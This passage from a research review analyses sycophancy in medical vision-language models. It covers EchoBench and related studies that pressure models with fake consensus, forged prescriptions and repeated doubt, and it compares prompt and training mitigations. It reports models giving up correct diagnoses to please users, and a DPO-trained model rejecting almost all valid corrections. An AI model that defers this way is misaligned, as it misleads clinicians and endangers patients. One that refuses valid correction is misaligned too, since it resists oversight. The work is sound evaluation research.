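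Shapira and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy and the acceptance of corrections from reliable sources share a mechanism in two small open models. They set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers. This reduced sycophancy and left general abilities largely intact, but it also made the models less likely to accept reliable corrections. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours rely partly on the same weights.

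Other results also suggest that what a model has learned affects whether it accepts the user's claim. Manoranjan and colleagues kept the symptoms in their text-only cases fixed and varied how far the patient's belief was from the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a closely related wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and an invented disease in none. Eight of the nine models resisted the belief more often as it became less plausible, although Gemma-3-27B still accepted the invented disease half the time. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the scan with a grey picture, the share of answers that changed after the model received the edited text rose from 56% to 68% for MedGemma, but only from 36% to 39% for LLaVA-Med.

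Aranya and Desai's results seem to show the opposite. They tested six models on 1,151 questions from three medical image datasets. The models that appeared to rely more on the image were more sycophantic. The researchers estimated this reliance, known as grounding, by comparing a model's word probabilities for a lightly and a heavily blurred image. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best grounding score on all three datasets, yet it gave up every correct answer under pressure, even though its average confidence in those answers was about 90%. By the calculation above, a model with such high confidence in an answer should usually keep it, unless the opposing source is very reliable. A unanimous panel of five radiologists might be that reliable, so some of these changes could be justified.

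Better-grounded models tended to be more sycophantic, but the link is weaker than it looks. The rank correlation between the hallucination score (lower means better grounding) and the sycophancy score was −0.53 across 18 combinations of model and dataset, but these came from only six models, each tested on three datasets. When each model's scores were averaged across datasets, the correlation was −0.49 and not statistically significant. The sycophancy score also weights each abandoned answer by the model's confidence, so two models that always give in, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%, score 0.9 and 0.6. Confident models may get better grounding scores too, because that measure is based on how uncertain their word choices are. LLaVA-1.5 had the worst grounding score on all three datasets and still gave in about 99% of the time, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between grounding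 and resisting pressure.

In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading commercial model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, each with either its real image or a blank one, and then challenged its answers. If the model deferred less when it could see more, it should have defended its answers better with the real image. After a false claim that three specialists agreed on another option, it changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When the user only asked whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% and 51.8%, so the image gave no protection there either.

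This is evidence against well-judged deference in that model, but it is limited because the false consensus was so effective that it left little room for a difference. The model could also reach the right answer from the text alone for 38 of the 60 questions, so the image may have added little to its confidence. Only four questions clearly required the image, and the model abandoned its correct answer to all four at the first challenge. In one, it correctly read a heart tracing as showing a heart attack in the front wall and ruled out one in the back wall. After the false consensus, it redescribed the same tracing to fit the back wall.

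A conversation recorded by Ahmed and colleagues is even harder to defend as reasonable deference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified two kidneys on a CT scan, and the user then presented a fake prescription that contradicted this. The model replied that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but in the same reply it changed its answer to match the prescription. It changed 715 correct answers after being shown such documents, and in 116 of those cases the same reply also rejected the document. EchoBench's single-letter answers would not reveal this kind of contradiction.

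## Whether prompts reduce deference and whether models accept correction

Yuan and colleagues tested three prompts for reducing sycophancy, one that warns the model to be careful and two that use examples. The sycophancy rate fell at least slightly for all 24 models, though a warning may do little for a model that rejects a fake document and still adopts its answer. The researchers also tested whether eight proprietary models would correct a mistake when the user objected.

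### Three changes to the prompt

All three changes are to the standing instruction that precedes the question. The simplest tells the model to rely on the image and established medical knowledge, and to check the user's claims against both before accepting them. The second replaces that advice with one bad example, in which a model agrees with a mistaken user. The third, which the paper calls "few-shot education", keeps the bad example and adds a good one, in which the model answers correctly despite the user's mistake.

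| Model | Sycophancy rate, no change (%) | Instruction (%) | One bad example (%) | One bad and one good example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.15 | 35.42 | 36.01 | 33.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.98 | 32.15 | 29.87 | 28.49 |
| Grok-2-Vision | 89.95 | 61.89 | 60.11 | 58.93 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 98.75 | 97.79 | 96.54 | 96.13 |
| Average of all 24 models | 73.7 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 62.8 |

The pair of examples works best for every model, but the instruction alone achieves most of the same reduction. The instruction lowers GPT-4.1's sycophancy rate by 23.7 points, and the two examples without the instruction lower it by 25.4 points.

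The proprietary models improved most. With two examples, their average sycophancy rate fell by 19 points, compared with 8 for the general-purpose open models and 4 for the medical-specific ones. Yuan and colleagues credit the proprietary models' better instruction-following and medical knowledge. Advice to check the image may also do little for models that extract little from images. DeepSeek-V3 probably received no images, and its rate fell only from 95.17% to 91.08%.

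The examples may also have let models reject the user's suggestion without looking at the image. In the sample prompts printed in the paper, the wrong diagnosis in the bad example is the same one the user suggests in the test question. It's unclear from the paper whether all the prompts follow this pattern.

EchoBench's test of prompts also lacks a control, such as an added instruction of similar length that gives no advice about users. Ahmed and colleagues found that an incidental addition can change the results considerably. To prevent refusals, they told the models in one version of their test that the documents were artificial and that no answer would affect a real patient. Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 77.8% of its correct answers to a user who cited specialists without this statement, but only 47.3% with it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate rose from 91.1% to 98.1% when the statement was added. Qwen3-VL-8B's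 30-point fall is about as large as Grok's improvement in EchoBench, the biggest of the 24, although the statement contained no advice about whether to trust the user.

### What a lower rate leaves open

A model that stops choosing the suggested wrong option may choose another wrong one. In the invented wrist X-ray question, it might answer "osteoarthritis" instead of "bone cyst" and still miss the fracture. Yuan and colleagues state that accuracy on neutral questions did not fall under any of the three prompts, but they give no figures. They also don't report accuracy on the biased questions, with or without the prompts.

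More importantly, EchoBench never tests whether a model with one of these prompts still accepts a correct suggestion. Because the user in the main test is always wrong, a model that ignored every user would do well. By the earlier calculation, such a model with GPT-4.1's accuracy would have a sycophancy rate of about 11%, a third of the lowest rate GPT-4.1 achieved with a new prompt. A model that always avoided the user's option would score 0%, and its accuracy on the biased questions might rise, since every suggestion would rule out a wrong answer. The example prompts could encourage models to avoid the user's option, because the user is wrong in every example. In a clinic, a model that did this would reject a radiologist's correct diagnosis of a fracture.

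Li and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA-1.5 accepts correction, using everyday images and having the user offer the right answer whenever the model had made a mistake. They then tried three remedies: a prompt telling the model to be confident and stand by what is right, fine-tuning that included 1,000 sample conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. Both kinds of training included cases where the model should hold firm and cases where it should accept the correction.

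| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Accepts a wrong suggestion (%) | Accepts a right correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| With the confidence prompt | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| With fine-tuning | 25.4 | 42.1 |
| With DPO | 5.4 | 1.7 |

The DPO version would rank best by sycophancy rate, yet it refused almost every valid correction. Only the fine-tuned version accepted right suggestions much more often than wrong ones, and it still rejected more than half of the right ones. These figures come from one older model, so they don't show that EchoBench's prompts also make GPT-4.1 or Claude reject valid corrections. They do show why a test of mitigation should measure how often a model accepts right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

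A resistant model can still use the image poorly. IDEFICS2, the most resistant of the six models that Aranya and Desai tested, scored worse on grounding than all three medical models.

### Separating the pressure from the evidence

Guo and colleagues proposed a more elaborate prompt, VIPER, that has the model work in two steps within a single reply. The model first summarizes the image findings and medical facts, leaving out appeals to authority, consensus or emotion. It then answers as a medical expert, citing the findings before it chooses an option. The user's message stays in the model's input, but the researchers expect the summary to draw the model's attention away from it.

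In principle, this is better than ignoring the user, because the summary can keep relevant medical facts the user mentions. But the summary could omit an expert's correct opinion as well as a wrong one, and the researchers report no test of that. They also state that VIPER preserves accuracy, but they give no figures to support this.

The main measure is how often the new prompt makes a model keep a correct answer that it had previously given up under pressure. VIPER succeeded in 40.6% of these cases on average across 16 models, compared with 24.5% for asking the model to reason step by step. Telling the model to act as a confident expert, a simpler method, averaged 35.8% and beat VIPER for LLaVA-Med (53.7% to 41.5%), MedDR (57.8% to 34.7%) and Gemma3-27B (60.0% to 39.1%).

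Even VIPER's small lead over the confident-expert prompt is doubtful. Its best result is 94.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but that model's average is 18.8% in the same paper's breakdown by type of pressure. If the lower figure is right, VIPER's overall average drops to 35.8%, level with the simpler prompt. VIPER did worst, at 17.7%, when the user drew attention to a specific wrong option. Of the study's seven kinds of pressure, this is the most similar to EchoBench's misleading sentences.

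### Correction after a first answer

EchoBench's correction experiments begin with a neutral question. After the model answers, the user challenges it in one of two ways. In one version, the user disagrees and asks it to choose again. In the other, the user names the right answer as their own opinion and asks whether the model is sure. The measure is

correction rate = (wrong first answers that become right) / (all wrong first answers).

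| Model | Accuracy on neutral questions (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) | Corrected, answer not given (%) | Corrected, answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 37.04 | 79.18 | 17.57 | 22.72 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 57.16 | 75.19 | 48.34 | 19.43 |
| Grok-2-Vision | 54.90 | 89.95 | 51.52 | 50.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.06 | 74.16 | 22.93 | 53.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.40 | 58.42 | 51.12 | 95.95 |
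| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.69 | 45.98 | 56.43 | 91.19 |
| GPT-4o | 63.10 | 57.81 | 47.24 | 48.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.31 | 59.15 | 39.94 | 17.42 |

Strangely, GPT-4.1 fixed 39.94% of its errors when the user merely objected, but only 17.42% when the user supplied the right answer. Qwen-VL-Max shows the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude fixed over 90% of their errors when given the answer, as one would expect.

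Yuan and colleagues conclude that correction reflects a model's "inherent helpfulness" more than its sycophancy. They reason that a sycophantic model could correct itself only if the user supplied the answer, whereas a helpful model could find it on its own. They measure helpfulness by accuracy on the neutral questions, so they are in effect claiming that models with more medical knowledge are better at fixing their mistakes.

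That is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it. The correlation between accuracy and correction without the answer is 0.68, which is not statistically significant, and it falls to 0.24 without Qwen-VL-Plus, which scored lowest on both measures. The evidence that sycophancy and accepting correction are different is somewhat better. Grok has the highest sycophancy rate of the eight but accepted the right answer only half the time, while Claude has the lowest rate and accepted it 91% of the time.

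The reasoning also doesn't account for luck. A sycophantic model can agree that it was wrong and pick another answer at random, which with four options gives it a one in three chance of being right. If random guessing gets 27% of questions right, as in the parent benchmark, a model that guesses and then guesses again among the remaining options will correct 27/73, or 37%, of its errors. GPT-4.1 corrected 39.94%, barely more than that. Five other models corrected 47% to 56%, so their second choices were probably better than random guesses. Qwen-VL-Plus and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell below 37%, perhaps because they often kept their first answer.

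When the user supplies the answer, a high correction rate could come from copying. A fair test would also have users offer wrong answers at the same point and in the same words, as Li and colleagues did. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would show whether the model can distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

### Overcorrection

The user in these experiments also challenges correct answers. Yuan and colleagues found that when the user didn't supply an answer, many models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, which they call overcorrection. An accurate model has more right answers to lose, so even a modest tendency to abandon them can outweigh the gains from correcting mistakes. Without being given the answer, GPT-4.1 corrects its mistakes on 13.5% of all questions, but if it also abandons more than 20% of its correct answers,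 the challenge lowers its overall accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues attribute overcorrection to unstable reasoning, and Felizzi and colleagues found a clear case of such instability. They expressed the same doubt to a commercial model ten times, without offering any argument, and it changed its answer 7.4 times on average. When the user instead claimed that three specialists favoured a particular option, the model changed its answer only 1.9 times on average, because it usually adopted that option and then kept it. On the questions that the model had reliably answered correctly before the experiment, 100 answers were different after ten rounds, and 99 of those had gone from right to wrong. This proportion is high partly because the model had almost no errors to fix.

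### Three challenges in a row

In a longer version of the correction test, the user first expresses mild doubt, then firmly rejects the answer, and finally states the right one. Yuan and colleagues report the share of each model's initial errors that it first corrected in each round. This makes the last round look less effective than it was, because a model that has already corrected most of its errors has few left to correct. The next table instead gives each round's corrections as a share of the errors still uncorrected when that round began.

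| Model | Mild doubt (%) | Firm rejection (%) | Right answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 18.4 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 46.6 | 6.4 | 14.9 |
| Grok-2-Vision | 50.9 | 3.8 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.8 | 7.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0 | 42.8 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.9 | 32.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 5.8 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.2 | 3.4 | 12.6 |

These figures suggest that the user's tentative tone doesn't fully explain why GPT-4.1 accepted so few corrections. In the single-challenge test, the user who supplied the answer was also more tentative and never directly called the first answer wrong. But in the longer test, the user stated the right answer flatly, and GPT-4.1 still accepted it for only 12.6% of its remaining errors. Tone also made little difference when the user gave no answer, since all eight models responded to mild doubt at almost the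 same rate as to the more direct objection in the single-challenge test.

Timing is a more likely explanation. GPT-4.1 followed 59% of the wrong suggestions that came with the question, but few of the right ones that came after it had answered. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the text-only study *Why LLMs Give In* found a similar split. Invented sources made models more sycophantic when they came with the question and less sycophantic when they came after the model had answered. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, however, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude accepted nearly all corrections.

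The correction rates across the rounds add up to 50.34% for GPT-4.1, 95.44% for Claude and 98.92% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These totals count every error that the model corrected at any point. A model that found the right answer after the first challenge apparently still faced the second, in which the user called its answer completely wrong, and it may then have abandoned the right answer. The totals could therefore be higher than the share of questions the model had right at the end.

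### Longer conversations

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models in text-only conversations with four rounds of objections, from mild confusion to open distrust of AI. GPT-4.1 kept 48.8% of its answers when it could name any diagnosis, but only 8.7% when it answered research questions with yes, no or maybe. The other OpenAI and Google models also changed their answers more often on the restricted questions. If the answer format caused this difference, EchoBench's single-letter answers make these models look more changeable than they would be in an ordinary consultation. But the two sets of questions also differed in content and scoring. A move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change, whereas a new diagnosis counted only if it contradicted the original.

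On the restricted questions, nine of the ten models gave up a larger share of their right answers than of their wrong ones. GPT-4.1 abandoned 97.5% of its right answers and about 87% of its wrong ones. So these models don't overcorrect only because they have more right answers to lose. Part of the gap may come from the answer "maybe", since Kim and colleagues noticed that some models tended to choose it and keep it. A wrong "maybe" is hard to dislodge because it already allows for some of the user's doubt.

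Of the ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the fewest of their free diagnoses, at 16.1% and 4.7%. In EchoBench's main test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest sycophancy rate of the proprietary models. These results are compatible, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also changed its answers readily in the correction experiments. A model can resist a suggestion that comes with the question and still back down when the user disputes its answer, so models may rank differently in the two situations.

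Ahmed and colleagues make a related criticism of EchoBench and similar benchmarks, which use multiple-choice questions and apply pressure in the question itself or in a single follow-up message. In their own conversations of up to ten rounds, 65% of the reversals came at the first objection and 99.7% within the first three, so a test with one objection would have missed about a third of them. EchoBench's longer experiment has three rounds, but Yuan and colleagues report only the corrections, not how many right answers the models gave up.
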